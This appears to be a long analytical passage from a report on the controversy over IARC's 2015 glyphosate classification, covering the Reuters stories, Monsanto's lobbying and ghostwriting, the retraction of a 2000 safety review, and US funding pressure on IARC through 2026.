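In *Special Report*, published by Reuters on 14 June 2017, Kelland (2017) wrote that Blair, the panel's chair, had gone to Lyon knowing of unpublished results from the Agricultural Health Study, a large cohort study of American pesticide applicators on which he was a senior researcher. Drafts from February and March 2013 showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL). Monsanto told Reuters that Blair had deliberately concealed the data, but gave no specific evidence.

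Monsanto's lawyers had questioned Blair under oath that March. He agreed that the data showed no evidence of an association, that including them would have lowered the panel's pooled estimate from human studies, and that IARC's review would have been different. But according to Wild, Blair answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether anything he had seen that day had changed the opinions he held at the meeting. He had also testified to a higher rate of NHL among farmers who sprayed on more days a year, which GMWatch, a campaign site, accuses Reuters of omitting. Blair could consistently accept that the pooled estimate would have fallen and still think the evidence in people was "limited".

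The panel could not have used the drafts, because IARC's rules allow only published or accepted studies. Two days after the story, IARC (2017) said that its staff had not known about the results. It would have been wise for Blair to tell them that a much larger analysis existed, so that IARC could consider postponing the meeting. But a chair who described unpublished findings to the panel would have invited members to weigh evidence that no outsider could check, which the rule is meant to prevent. Members did consider the cohort's earlier published results, which had also shown no clear increase.

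It is harder to explain why the cohort's researchers had not published. In October 2014 they published a paper on pesticides and NHL that covered insecticides, fungicides and fumigants but left out weedkillers, although at least ten of their earlier papers had included all four. Blair said there was too much for one paper. His colleague Michael Alavanja instead cited a lack of statistical power and the need for a full evaluation of glyphosate and all cancers.

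Kelland also quoted an email from February 2014 in which Alavanja said it would be "irresponsible" not to seek publication in time to influence IARC. Alavanja was writing about a planned Monograph on pesticides, and the 2015 panel evaluated four insecticides as well as glyphosate. The paper of October 2014 published the insecticide results in time. The email looks damning because the glyphosate results did not appear until November 2017, but Blair said the decision to drop the glyphosate data came several months before IARC chose to review the chemical. The part of the email Kelland quotes does not show whether the manuscript still included weedkillers.

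Reuters asked two statisticians whether there was a scientific reason for the delay. David Spiegelhalter of the University of Cambridge saw none. Robert Tarone, a former colleague of Blair's, called the omission "inexplicable". Reuters described both as independent of Monsanto, but IARC pointed out that Tarone had acknowledged being paid to consult with a lawyer representing the company. According to a later update to Gillam (2017), an analysis by U.S. Right to Know, court filings show that Monsanto gave Kelland the documents and a set of talking points. This explains the story's slant, but Blair's testimony is still genuine.

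The missing data would have moved the panel's pooled relative risk closer to 1, and it probably would no longer have been statistically significant. The panel's figure of 1.3 was only just significant. Replacing the cohort's 2005 result in that average with its 2017 result for the heaviest users, 0.87, gives roughly 1.13, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.38. The 2013 drafts would also have lowered the average, though not to exactly that figure.

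Blair also knew about a second set of unpublished results, according to Heitz. The North American Pooled Project combined case-control studies from the United States and Canada, including some that the panel relied on. Its odds ratio for glyphosate and NHL was 1.43 before adjustment for three other pesticides. In slides from June 2015, it was 1.22 after adjustment, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.63. It fell to 1.04 when the researchers also left out answers from relatives of patients who had died.

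If members had seen both sets of results, they might have graded the human evidence "inadequate". Under the rules in force in 2015, that grade and sufficient evidence in animals would normally have put glyphosate in Group 2B, unless the panel used the mechanistic evidence to move it up to 2A. Members might equally have kept the grade of "limited", because several case-control studies would still have been positive. Reuters was therefore right that the data mattered. Monsanto's further claim, that Blair hid the data to get the result he wanted, remains unproven.

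### The edited chapter on animals

Four months later, Reuters compared a draft of the Monograph with the published text. *In glyphosate review, WHO cancer agency edited out 'non-carcinogenic' findings* (2017) reported ten significant changes to the chapter on animal studies. Each one deleted a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes tumours, or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Monsanto had obtained the draft through the lawsuits, but a court order still kept the other chapters confidential, so Reuters saw just over 10 pages of a 92-page review.

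A reprint in Food Quality & Safety gives examples. For the 1983 mouse experiment with the disputed kidney tumours, the published text adds a statistical calculation that found a significant result where earlier analysts had not. It also omits the draft's statement that a panel of pathologists "unanimously" agreed with the original investigators that glyphosate was unrelated to potentially precancerous growths in these mice. For another mouse experiment, the draft had called the blood-vessel cancers "not significant" in both sexes.

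IARC (2017) replied that most of the differences concerned a single review article, which a Monsanto scientist had co-written. The draft had repeated the article's conclusions. At the meeting, members decided that the article contained too little information for them to judge those conclusions independently, so they removed the conclusions but still described the reported findings. IARC added that its staff do not write or revise Monographs, and that the changes came out of the panel's joint discussion. Reuters approached 16 members, and none would or could say who had made the changes or why.

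The explanation is plausible, since people write drafts before a meeting so that the group can revise them there. A panel that came to see the mouse tumours as significant would remove sentences calling them insignificant, so ten edits in one direction are not surprising. Heitz, citing the deposition of another member, Matthew Ross, says the panel raised its grade for the animal evidence on the second-to-last day. If so, the edits reflect a late change of mind on a close question, which makes the grade look less secure but does not make it dishonest.

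IARC's answer is still incomplete. Its statement accounts for only "most" of the changes. At the 2018 trial, Portier was asked about a review article, apparently the same one, and its attached data tables, and he agreed that the panel could have examined the data if it had had time. That reason reflects worse on the panel than a lack of detail would. But the tables might not have helped Monsanto, because Portier later reported about 30 significant tumour findings from the manufacturers' experiments, many more than the panel had identified.

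Anyone can check the new calculation, because the published volume gives the tumour counts. The calculation is correct for a one-sided test, which detects only increases, but a two-sided test gives a probability of about 7%, which is above the usual threshold. The deletion of the pathologists' opinion is harder to defend. EFSA later treated the absence of precancerous changes as evidence that glyphosate had not caused the tumours, and readers of the Monograph would have benefited from knowing what the pathologists concluded.

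IARC keeps its drafts private to protect members from pressure, and it points out that the US National Research Council does the same. As a result, it cannot prove its account of how the drafts were edited. IARC could have answered most of the Reuters story, without naming anyone, by publishing a short note on why the panel had changed its mind about the mouse studies.

### Does IARC find that everything causes cancer?

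Critics often point out that, out of roughly 1,000 agents, IARC had found only one that was probably not carcinogenic. In a briefing for its governing bodies, IARC (2018) replied that panels had put 502 of 1,003 agents in Group 3 ("not classifiable"), 120 in Group 1 (carcinogenic) and 380 in Groups 2A and 2B (probably and possibly carcinogenic). In half of the evaluations, therefore, the panels did not find the agent even possibly carcinogenic.

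IARC's better argument is that it selects agents to which people are exposed and which some evidence or suspicion already links to cancer. A hospital that tests only patients with symptoms will get many positive results even if its tests are accurate. Likewise, the share of agents in each group cannot show whether the panels are too ready to find a hazard. The only real test would be to give panels agents that nobody suspects, which would be a poor use of their time.

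The figures IARC cited are also less reassuring now. Between January 2018 and October 2026, the list grew by 57 agents. The number in Groups 1, 2A and 2B rose by 62, while Group 3 shrank by four. These are net changes, since some agents moved up from Group 3, as atrazine did, and some new ones may have entered it. Even so, the large number of unclassifiable agents comes mostly from older evaluations and is weak evidence of how panels decide today. Tighter selection of agents or more lenient grading could explain the change, and the counts alone cannot show which.

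IARC also argues that its panels are cautious, since agents that it re-evaluates usually move to a higher group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because IARC re-evaluates an agent when substantial new evidence appears, and researchers keep studying the agents that worry them. One would therefore expect more moves up than down even if the first classification had been fair. Panels do sometimes move an agent down, as one did with coffee in 2016.

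The critics have a point that the scheme is lopsided. Placing an agent in Group 3 does not mean it is safe, so IARC cannot cite the number of agents there as proof that panels often find products safe. But the lack of a "safe" category affects every agent, so it does not explain why the glyphosate panel chose Group 2A rather than 2B or 3.

### Is the scheme out of date?

In 2016 Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London, and nine colleagues attacked the design of the system in a paper called *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society*. They argued that such schemes rest on the 1970s idea that chemicals are either carcinogens or non-carcinogens. Agents differ enormously in potency and in how they cause tumours, yet a hazard scheme can put processed meat in the same class as mustard gas.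 Boobis and his colleagues warned of health scares, needless costs and the loss of useful products, and wanted an international method that would consider hazard together with dose and exposure.

*IARC Monographs* (2015), a defence by the epidemiologist Neil Pearce and 123 colleagues, went online that February, before the glyphosate meeting and more than a year before Boobis's critique. It could not respond to either, though people often set it against Boobis's paper. Pearce and his colleagues examined earlier complaints that panels overlooked the weaknesses of studies and that members were biased. They found these complaints unconvincing and argued that disagreement by individual scientists does not show that the process has failed, but accepted that the process could be improved.

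Both groups had interests in the matter. Boobis had chaired the FAO/WHO meeting that found glyphosate residues in food unlikely to cause cancer. At the time he was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded largely by companies, including Monsanto. His co-author Douglas Wolf worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta. On the other side, many of Pearce's co-authors had sat on Working Groups, and Blair, the paper's second author, was about to chair the glyphosate panel. The 124 signatures show that IARC had broad support in the field, but many signatories were vouching for a process they had taken part in.

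Jonathan Samet, who worked on IARC's 2019 revision, had also defended the agency in 2015. In a statement quoted in testimony on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, he endorsed Pearce's conclusion and compared the attacks on IARC's methods and members to the tobacco industry's tactics. The comparison may accurately describe some of the critics, but it does not address the argument about dose.

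IARC has better support from outside the agency. According to IARC's 2018 briefing, the US National Research Council described its review method as a model in several reports, and reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health gave its latest funding application a nearly perfect score. The briefing also cites a 2014 review that gave the programme top marks, but members of IARC's Scientific Council sat on that panel.

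Boobis and his colleagues are right that the public learns very little about how dangerous a substance is from a class based only on the strength of evidence. IARC could partly meet the objection by publishing a rough indication of potency beside each classification when the data allow it. IARC argues for keeping hazard separate from risk because estimating risk means extrapolating beyond the observed data. Neither argument does much to show whether the 2015 panel was biased. The EU also classifies chemicals by hazard, and Boobis and his colleagues criticised its system along with IARC's. ECHA used the EU system and decided that glyphosate did not qualify as a carcinogen, so a hazard scheme did not force the panel to reach its conclusion.

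## What did Monsanto and its allies do about the finding?

Monsanto planned its response to the glyphosate evaluation before the panel met. The plans are public because thousands of people sued over Roundup, and their lawyers obtained the company's emails, slides and strategy papers. Krimsky (2018) notes that lawsuits over lead, asbestos and tobacco had exposed other industries in the same way.

Plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong incentive to publicise the most damaging documents, and an email in which an employee proposes something doesn't prove that anyone did it. The fullest official account, *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018), is also partisan. Democratic staff on the US House Science Committee wrote it to counter a hearing on IARC called by the committee's Republican chairman.

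### The plan of February 2015

In October 2014 William Heydens, a Monsanto product safety scientist, wrote to colleagues that the company had a "vulnerability" in epidemiology and potential vulnerabilities in exposure, genetic damage and mode of action. The minority staff take this as proof that Monsanto knew the evidence was against it. Heydens may only have been forecasting what a panel would find persuasive. If so, his forecast left out the animal studies, which the panel graded "sufficient".

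Monsanto's *Preparedness and Engagement Plan for IARC Carcinogen Rating of Glyphosate* dates from 17 February 2015, two weeks before the meeting. The company expected a Group 2B rating ("possibly carcinogenic") and thought Group 2A less likely. It wanted to protect Roundup's reputation and its freedom to sell it, and to spread its account of the science before "unfounded claims" became popular opinion. It also wanted to "provide cover for regulatory agencies" so that they would keep renewing glyphosate's approval.

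The phrase about cover probably means that Monsanto wanted to give regulators public support for a decision they had made before and were likely to make again, though it sounds like a secret arrangement with them.

Much of the plan was ordinary lobbying. Monsanto intended to support three new papers on epidemiology and toxicology, and to have farmers' associations write to regulators. U.S. Right to Know counts more than a dozen "industry partners" in the plan, including trade associations and professors. According to EcoWatch's *How Monsanto Manufactured ‘Outrage’ at Chemical Cancer Classification It Expected*, Monsanto picked Sense About Science, a group active in Britain and the United States, to lead the industry's response. Being named in the plan doesn't show that a group had agreed to anything, and some of these groups would have criticised IARC anyway.

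Monsanto also hid its own part, which is harder to excuse. One of the partners was Academics Review, a website that presented itself as an association of independent professors. In 2010, Eric Sachs, who led Monsanto's science policy, discussed the site with its co-founder Bruce Chassy, a food scientist at the University of Illinois. Sachs suggested paying experts to respond to allegations, and wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the site's credibility.

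Sachs also asked Henry Miller, a physician at the Hoover Institution who wrote for *Forbes*, for an article that would appear before IARC's decision. Sachs told colleagues in *Internal Monsanto Email Detailing Company Effort to Preemptively Criticize IARC* (2015) that a Monsanto team would prepare a draft and Miller would edit it "to make it his own". *Forbes* ran the article in March, largely unchanged from Monsanto's draft, under the title "March Madness from the United Nations". When *Forbes* found out about the draft in 2017, it removed everything Miller had written for the site, because its contributors have to disclose conflicts of interest and submit only their own writing.

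### "Junk science"

After IARC announced its finding on 20 March 2015, Monsanto called it "junk science" and immediately asked WHO to retract it, according to IARC. Philip Miller, the company's head of global regulatory affairs, called the classification "starkly at odds with every scientific body" in AgriBusiness Global's *Monsanto Calls for Retraction of WHO’s Glyphosate Assessment*. Another executive, Robert Fraley, wanted WHO to account for the studies the panel had used and those it had disregarded, according to AgriBusiness Global's *Monsanto’s Fraley ‘Outraged’ by WHO Glyphosate Assessment*. His request was fair, since the panel had so far published only a short summary.

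Monsanto also drafted reactions for other people to give. The lines for "Academics" included the claim that IARC had done "the public a disservice by creating baseless fears". A professor who repeated this would have sounded independent of the company.

In private, Monsanto's staff had sometimes been more cautious. Donna Farmer, a Monsanto toxicologist, warned colleagues in 2003 that they could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen, because the company had not done "the necessary testing on the formulation". Farmer was describing a gap in the testing, though the minority staff present her warning as an admission that Roundup does damage. EFSA pointed to a similar gap in 2015 when it asked EU countries to examine formulations further.

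By June 2015 Monsanto was tracking the classification's consequences country by country. In its *Document Summarizing the Consequences of an IARC 2A Classification* (2015), staff noted that regulators in the United States, the EU, Brazil, Japan and elsewhere would wait for the full Monograph before deciding whether to act. Staff also credited the company's discussions with winning a renewed registration for one Roundup product. GMWatch describes another June 2015 document that set out plans for "significant outreach within the US government" and for persuading WHO to issue a "clarification", but WHO left the classification in place.

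### Contacts with EPA

IARC says Monsanto privately lobbied EPA to reject the finding. The review article *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* adds that industry gave EPA "talking points". Companies routinely lobby their regulators, and EPA is free to ignore them.

Monsanto's dealings with Jess Rowland, a senior EPA official, are more troubling. EPA was already assessing glyphosate when the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, another federal body, began its own review. Monsanto tried to use its influence at EPA to stop that review, according to an essay by Krimsky that GMWatch reposted. Daniel Jenkins, who handled regulatory matters for Monsanto, described a conversation with Rowland in an email quoted by The Daily Meal. He wrote that Rowland wanted to establish some coordination between the agencies and talked about whether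 he could "kill" something, apparently the second review.

Jenkins's email is a second-hand account, and an employee has a reason to make his contacts sound useful. In May 2017 EPA's inspector general opened an investigation into reports that an EPA employee had colluded with Monsanto on "a biased review". An official should not discuss with the manufacturer how to prevent a second opinion, even if two agencies may have good reason to avoid duplicating work. But Rowland's actions cannot explain why the European agencies also disagreed with IARC.

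The industry also tried to influence who would advise EPA. In October 2016 the trade association CropLife America asked the agency to drop the epidemiologist Peter Infante from its scientific panel on glyphosate, claiming he was biased against industry. Infante sent a rebuttal. EPA removed him before the panel met in December and gave no reason, according to a 2018 staff report by House Science Committee Democrats. The Democrats link the removal to Scott Pruitt's EPA, but Pruitt did not take over the agency until February 2017. CropLife was entitled to object, and Infante was able to respond. The problem is EPA's silence, because outsiders can't tell whether the agency found the objection convincing or gave in to pressure.

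### The Intertek panel

Heydens estimated the cost of a scientific rebuttal before IARC had reached its finding. In an email of 19 February 2015, which a court filing made public as *Email Correspondence Wherein William Heydens Suggests Experts Could Edit and Sign* (2017), he wrote that a paper with outside experts in every field might cost $250,000 or more. He suggested it would be cheaper to hire experts only for the contested areas and have Monsanto staff "ghost-write" the sections on exposure, toxicology and genetic damage. Other scientists could lend their names, and "they would just edit & sign".

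The minority staff think Heydens was discussing a review of rodent studies by the German toxicologist Helmut Greim and three co-authors. They are probably mistaken, because Greim's review came out in March 2015, whereas Heydens was planning a paper whose contents would depend on the result of the IARC meeting. His proposal looks much more like what Monsanto did next.

Monsanto convened a panel of outside experts through the consultancy Intertek to review IARC's evaluation. The experts found no evidence that glyphosate causes cancer and published their papers in 2016 in a sponsored issue of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. The title of the main paper credited "four independent expert panels". Four of the experts, including Greim and the pathologist Gary Williams, had previously consulted for Monsanto, according to a published declaration that IARC quotes.

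Monsanto's managers had wanted to hide other ties. In November 2015 John Acquavella, a retired Monsanto scientist who was working on the review as a paid consultant, noticed that his name was missing from a conference poster. Heydens replied that management had decided not to list him or Larry Kier as an author because both had worked for the company. "We call that ghost writing and it is unethical," Acquavella wrote back. After he objected, Heydens called it a "huge misunderstanding", and Monsanto added Acquavella's name.

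The journal published a correction to the main paper in 2018. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), three glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received an expression of concern and lengthy corrections that year. The authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's involvement in the papers.

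In a press report that GMWatch reposted, Monsanto denied that its scientists had ghostwritten the paper Heydens proposed or any earlier one, and said the paper had gone through "rigorous peer review". But peer reviewers judge the argument in a manuscript and usually can't tell who wrote it. The panel's conclusion may still be right, since several regulators agreed with it, but it doesn't count as an independent opinion.

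### Subpoenas and records requests

By November 2016, Monsanto's lawyers had served subpoenas on American members of the Working Group and their employers, demanding drafts, emails and other communications about IARC and glyphosate. They also sent other members and IARC staff letters that IARC called "intimidating".

Others used freedom-of-information laws to seek records from US government scientists. In its answers to Reuters, IARC (2016) named some of the requesters, including the Free Market Environmental Law Clinic and Hollingsworth, a law firm that represented Monsanto. The law firm Sidley Austin asked for records about IARC's funding.

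Monsanto faced thousands of lawsuits over the finding, so it could reasonably ask how the scientists had reached it, and the plaintiffs were using the same legal process to obtain Monsanto's emails. But responding was harder for the panel members, who were scientists with other jobs and had attended an eight-day meeting, than for Monsanto, which could spread the work over its lawyers and staff. Some of the emails the panel members handed over apparently reached journalists, and others reached Congress. Scientists who watched this would have learned that joining a Working Group could expose years of their correspondence.

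IARC wrote to the panel members about the requests in April 2016. IARC and WHO held that scientists can deliberate openly only if their drafts stay confidential, and that the United Nations' legal immunities protect those drafts from disclosure. Monsanto described this in an internal summary as "trying to hide the truth", and accused IARC of directing American institutions to disobey open-records laws. In making this complaint, Monsanto ignored the fact that its own observer had attended the deliberations with access to all the meeting documents.

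### The chemistry council's campaign

On 25 January 2017 the American Chemistry Council launched the Campaign for Accuracy in Public Health Research, mainly to reform the Monographs programme. The council was concerned with more than glyphosate, because IARC evaluates many of the chemicals that the council's members make. The council had already accused IARC in 2016 of "a fundamentally-flawed process that yields questionable results".

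The council announced the campaign itself and never hid its role, so the campaign wasn't a front group. The minority staff partly concede this, though they describe the campaign in a chapter on front groups. An industry that openly argues for a different method is doing ordinary advocacy. The council also took its case directly to IARC in 2018, when the agency was revising the Preamble, with mixed results.

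CropLife International, the global pesticide association, also approached the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which sit on IARC's Governing Council. Industry allies in Washington questioned the agency's American funding.

### The review of 2000

In his February 2015 email, Heydens also reminded his colleagues that having outsiders sign Monsanto's text was "how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000". He meant a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* by the toxicologists Robert Kroes, Ian Munro and Gary Williams, who was later on the Intertek panel. The three had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people.

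Monsanto had needed a reassuring review at the time. In 1999 it hired James Parry, a geneticist at Swansea University, to evaluate four studies of genetic damage. He disappointed the company by concluding that glyphosate could cause such damage through oxidative stress. IARC's panel reached a similar conclusion in 2015. Staff discussed how to "move" Parry from his position by giving him more data, and declined to pay for all the further tests he suggested. In September 1999 Heydens wrote that Monsanto wanted to "find/develop" an expert who was comfortable with the evidence on genetic damage and could influence regulators. The review by Williams, Kroes and Munro appeared in April 2000.

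Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, report in Undark (2025) that Monsanto employees congratulated one another on "writing" the paper. One employee hoped it would become "'the' reference" on Roundup's safety.

Bayer replies in Undark (2026) that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the paper's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists. The thanks were for exposure assessments, "scientific support" and "many other discussions", which would not tell a reader that employees had written parts of the text. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, found "no evidence" in 2017 that he had broken its rules on ghostwriting, but after only a quick review. Heydens had no obvious reason to invent the story in a private email. Monsanto staff probably wrote a substantial part of the paper, though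 the exact share is unclear.

The review stayed in the scientific literature for eight more years, apparently because no one had complained to Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief. Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal on 25 July 2025. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that theirs was the first complaint to reach him, and that the journal could have acted in 2017. The journal published the retraction notice online at the end of November 2025. Van den Berg's main reasons were that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the paper without credit, and that it based its conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other studies existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

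In July 2026 Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 colleagues called the retraction "censorship" in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* and asked the journal to reverse it. They are right that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the review had disclosed their absence, and that van den Berg identified no false data. But an editor can reasonably withdraw a paper that misled readers about who wrote it, because they would have trusted a company's account of its own product less.

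The editorial weakens its case by citing, as independent support, Greim's 2015 review, which a Monsanto employee co-authored, and the Intertek panel's 2016 papers, with Williams himself as lead author. Greim also signed the editorial, as did Roger McClellan, who edited the journal that published the review and the panel's papers.

Taylor & Francis, which publishes that journal, was investigating two more papers in June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). One is Greim's review. David Saltmiras, the Monsanto employee among its authors, wrote in a summary of his work that he "ghost wrote" it. Bayer calls the allegation "absurd" because the paper names Saltmiras as an author. Readers could see that Monsanto had taken part, but it remains unclear how much the other authors contributed.

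The other paper is a 2013 review of genetic damage by Kier and David Kirkland, a British toxicologist. The evidence against it looks thinner. Heydens named both men in his email as possible signatories of a future paper, which doesn't show who wrote the 2013 review. Kirkland says the review "was not ghostwritten" and that he and Kier were solely responsible for the text.

How much regulators relied on the 2000 review is also disputed. In a notice that The Fayette County Record quotes, Van den Berg called it a "cornerstone" in the assessment of glyphosate's safety. Kaurov and Oreskes found that it was among the top 0.1% of papers on glyphosate by citations, and policy documents kept citing it without criticism after 2017.

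But EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, and the big agencies read the underlying company studies directly, so the retraction does little to undermine their conclusions. The review probably mattered more to people without access to those studies, who could easily have mistaken Monsanto's interpretation of its data for independent confirmation.

### What the campaign achieved

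WHO never retracted the finding, and glyphosate is still in Group 2A. Regulators did keep approving the weedkiller, as Monsanto had hoped in its plan. But they had approved it for decades before the campaign and had their own scientific reasons for disagreeing with IARC, so it is hard to attribute much of their continued approval to Monsanto.

The campaign had more effect on the public argument. Within two years of IARC's finding, anyone who looked up glyphosate would have found sponsored papers, opinion pieces and news stories that questioned IARC's competence. Some of the criticism was sound, including the point about the unpublished cohort results, which Monsanto had quietly passed to Reuters.

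The scientists on the panel had to deal with subpoenas and lawyers' letters, and some were questioned under oath. IARC had to defend itself to its member states, Congress and the press. By October 2017 it was refusing to answer what it called "baseless, defamatory statements" from Monsanto or others acting for the company (IARC, 2017).

Monsanto also harmed itself. It had a respectable scientific case that several regulators agreed with, and it could have made that case under its own name. Because it hid its role in some of the papers and articles, readers now have reason to wonder who wrote the others.

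## What has pressure from the United States done to IARC?

The US government helps fund IARC, so Monsanto's allies in Washington could put pressure on its budget as well as criticise it. Members of Congress threatened that funding between 2016 and 2018, at the height of the glyphosate dispute. Under President Trump's second administration, the United States has left WHO, paid IARC no dues for 2025 and publicly attacked the Monographs. The evidence falls short of showing that the US has defunded IARC, though people sometimes say it has.

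### Where IARC's money comes from

IARC took in about €55 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Report, Report of the External Auditor, and Financial Statements* (2026). About €24.9 million came from assessed contributions, the dues that each Participating State must pay, and €25.1 million came from voluntary contributions, which include research grants. Most of the rest came from publication sales and interest.

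The Participating States split the first 70% of the regular budget equally. They divide the other 30% into units assigned by national resources, with countries in the top group paying eight units each and those in the bottom group paying none. IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027* (2026) puts the 2026 total at €25,710,696, shared among 29 countries. Each country's equal share is €620,603, and one unit is about €132,986. The United States, which is in the top group, therefore owes €620,603 + 8 × €132,986, or about €1.68 million.

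That is 6.6% of the regular budget, the same as China and Japan pay and less than three times what Hungary or Morocco pays. If the US stopped paying for good, the loss would hurt, but IARC could survive it. At the end of 2025 the agency also had €20.3 million in a special fund controlled by its Governing Council, on which the Participating States sit.

The US has more leverage through research grants than through its dues. IARC signed 98 funding contracts worth over €20.6 million in 2025, and IARC's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (2026) lists the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first among four major funders. The minutes don't say how much NIH gave, but about 8% of that total would match the American dues, and NIH very probably gave more. IARC's *The United-States experience* (2026) counts more than 110 US-funded projects over the past decade. Some of that money came from private bodies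 such as the Gates Foundation and the American Cancer Society, and the government can't simply cut it off.

Grants also let a government choose which part of IARC's work to damage. Dues go into a common budget that pays for cancer statistics and training as well as the Monographs. But NIH has supported the Monographs directly for many years, so it could withdraw that support and leave the rest of IARC's work alone. IARC would struggle to fill the gap from its other grants, because donors attached conditions to more than 99% of its voluntary income in 2025.

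IARC's register of serious risks includes the possibility that the Monographs programme will lose outside funding "due to lobbying from stakeholders". Its planned responses include finding other donors, using AI to help review the literature and, if necessary, finishing fewer Monographs each year.

The US supplies IARC with experts as well as money. IARC says that 140 American experts contributed to its main evaluations and tumour classifications between 2020 and 2025. Working Groups would be harder to fill if American government scientists stopped coming, because they need people who know the chemical in question.

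### The first threat, 2016–2018

During the first round, members of Congress wrote to NIH and to IARC questioning the agency's methods and its American funding. In February 2018 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the Monographs and glyphosate. Wild, then IARC's director, defended the panel in writing. NIH's own reviewers had given IARC's latest funding application a nearly perfect score, which was good evidence against the suggestion that NIH was paying for bad science.

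The House Appropriations Committee then targeted IARC's funding. Genetic Literacy Project's *Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC* (2018) reported in August that the committee had withheld IARC's American funding, about $2 million a year, or roughly the size of the annual dues, because of the glyphosate classification. A committee can't cut a budget alone, as the headline implies, because both chambers and the president have to agree on spending.

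IARC's later accounts suggest that the threat did no lasting financial damage. At the start of 2025 the US owed €1,158,314, less than one year's dues. IARC's tables date the debt to 2023 or 2024, depending on the edition, so if Congress withheld a payment in 2018 or 2019, the US has since paid it. NIH also kept funding IARC projects, including during Trump's first term.

### What has happened since 2025

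The second round is harder to read because several things happened at once, and only some of them were aimed at IARC.

| Date | Event | What kind of pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump orders withdrawal from WHO | Withdrawal, but not from IARC |
| During 2025 | The US pays IARC nothing towards its dues | Withheld money |
| 22 January 2026 | The US formally leaves WHO | Withdrawal, but not from IARC |
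| March 2026 | A news report says NIH is cutting ties with IARC | Withheld money and expertise, if correct |
| 27 May 2026 | US delegates criticise IARC's vocabulary and join its new budget committee | Words, from a country acting as a member |
| 8 June 2026 | The State Department and the health department denounce the Monographs | Words |

The dates of the WHO exit come from the US health department, as quoted by Bichelman (2026) in *Truth or Rumor*. Leaving WHO did not take the US out of IARC, which has its own statute and members. A country's IARC membership ends six months after it gives notice. Iran gave notice on 20 February 2026, so its membership was due to end on 20 August. Iran's unpaid dues go back to 2018, and nothing connects its departure with the Monographs.

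The US was still a member of IARC in mid-2026. Its delegates sat with the other Participating States in May, and a copy of IARC's contributions page from July still lists American dues for 2026 and 2027. The US withdrawal from WHO may create a legal difficulty, because the Governing Council's rules provide for members of WHO to apply to join IARC. In its open discussions on 27 May, the Council doesn't seem to have addressed whether a country that has since left WHO can stay indefinitely.

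### The unpaid bill

The table shows how the American debt grew.

| Date | Owed from earlier years | Owed for the current year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2025 | €1,158,314 | | €1,158,314 |
| 31 December 2025 | €1,158,314 | €1,657,250 | €2,815,564 |
| 20 February 2026 | €2,815,564 | €1,684,494 | €4,500,058 |

The first €1.16 million was already overdue before Trump returned to office, which may have been ordinary lateness. By May 2025 the US had paid neither that debt nor its 2025 dues, according to IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions*. It paid nothing for the rest of the year. China and Japan, which owed the same amount for 2025, paid in full.

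*Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026) shows that IARC had collected only about a third of that year's dues by February. China, Japan and France had not paid yet either, so the February figure is less alarming than it looks. The United States is a worse risk than a government that pays late, because it has already missed one whole year, but the February table doesn't show that it intended to miss a second. The minutes of 27 May don't mention an American payment.

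IARC's records contain no reason for the non-payment. The dispute over glyphosate may be the reason, but an administration that was leaving WHO might have stopped paying WHO's cancer agency anyway. The US cited IARC's classifications as the reason for only two of its actions in the two rounds, the 2018 committee decision and the June 2026 statement.

The US may have lost its vote in IARC's Governing Council because of its debt. IARC's statute, as quoted in a paper on the agency's finances (IARC, 2026), denies a vote to any country whose arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding year. By the start of 2026 the US owed €2.8 million from earlier years, more than the €1.7 million due for 2025, so on those figures it should have lost its vote. The minutes of 27 May record each resolution as "adopted" without a count of votes, so it's unclear whether anyone applied the rule.

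### Is NIH breaking with IARC?

In March 2026, Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026) reprinted part of a news report that NIH was cutting ties with the agency. NIH had not announced the decision. The report said the decision would also likely end IARC's long-running work with several federal bodies, including the National Cancer Institute and NIEHS, the institute that later produced the November reviews of glyphosate.

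This would matter more than the unpaid dues, since NIH supplies both grants and collaborators. But the only evidence is one report of an unannounced decision, and the reprinted part of that report includes no document or statement from NIH.

Some of IARC's records fit the report. In February, the agency's Scientific Council stressed an "urgent need for sustainable financing" for the Monographs. Elisabete Weiderpass, IARC's director, told the Governing Council in May that the scientists had acknowledged the long-standing American contribution to the programme, and that her staff were looking for more varied funding (IARC's minutes). An agency that expected to lose a donor would say these things, but an agency with a flat budget would also say them every year.

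Other records suggest that any withdrawal by NIH had not yet affected IARC's accounts. The contracts IARC signed in 2025 were worth more than those it signed in either of the two previous years, and NIH was among the main funders. In April 2026, a month after the news report, IARC was still describing NIH's support for the Monographs in the present tense. If NIH has pulled out, the loss should appear in the figures for 2026 and later.

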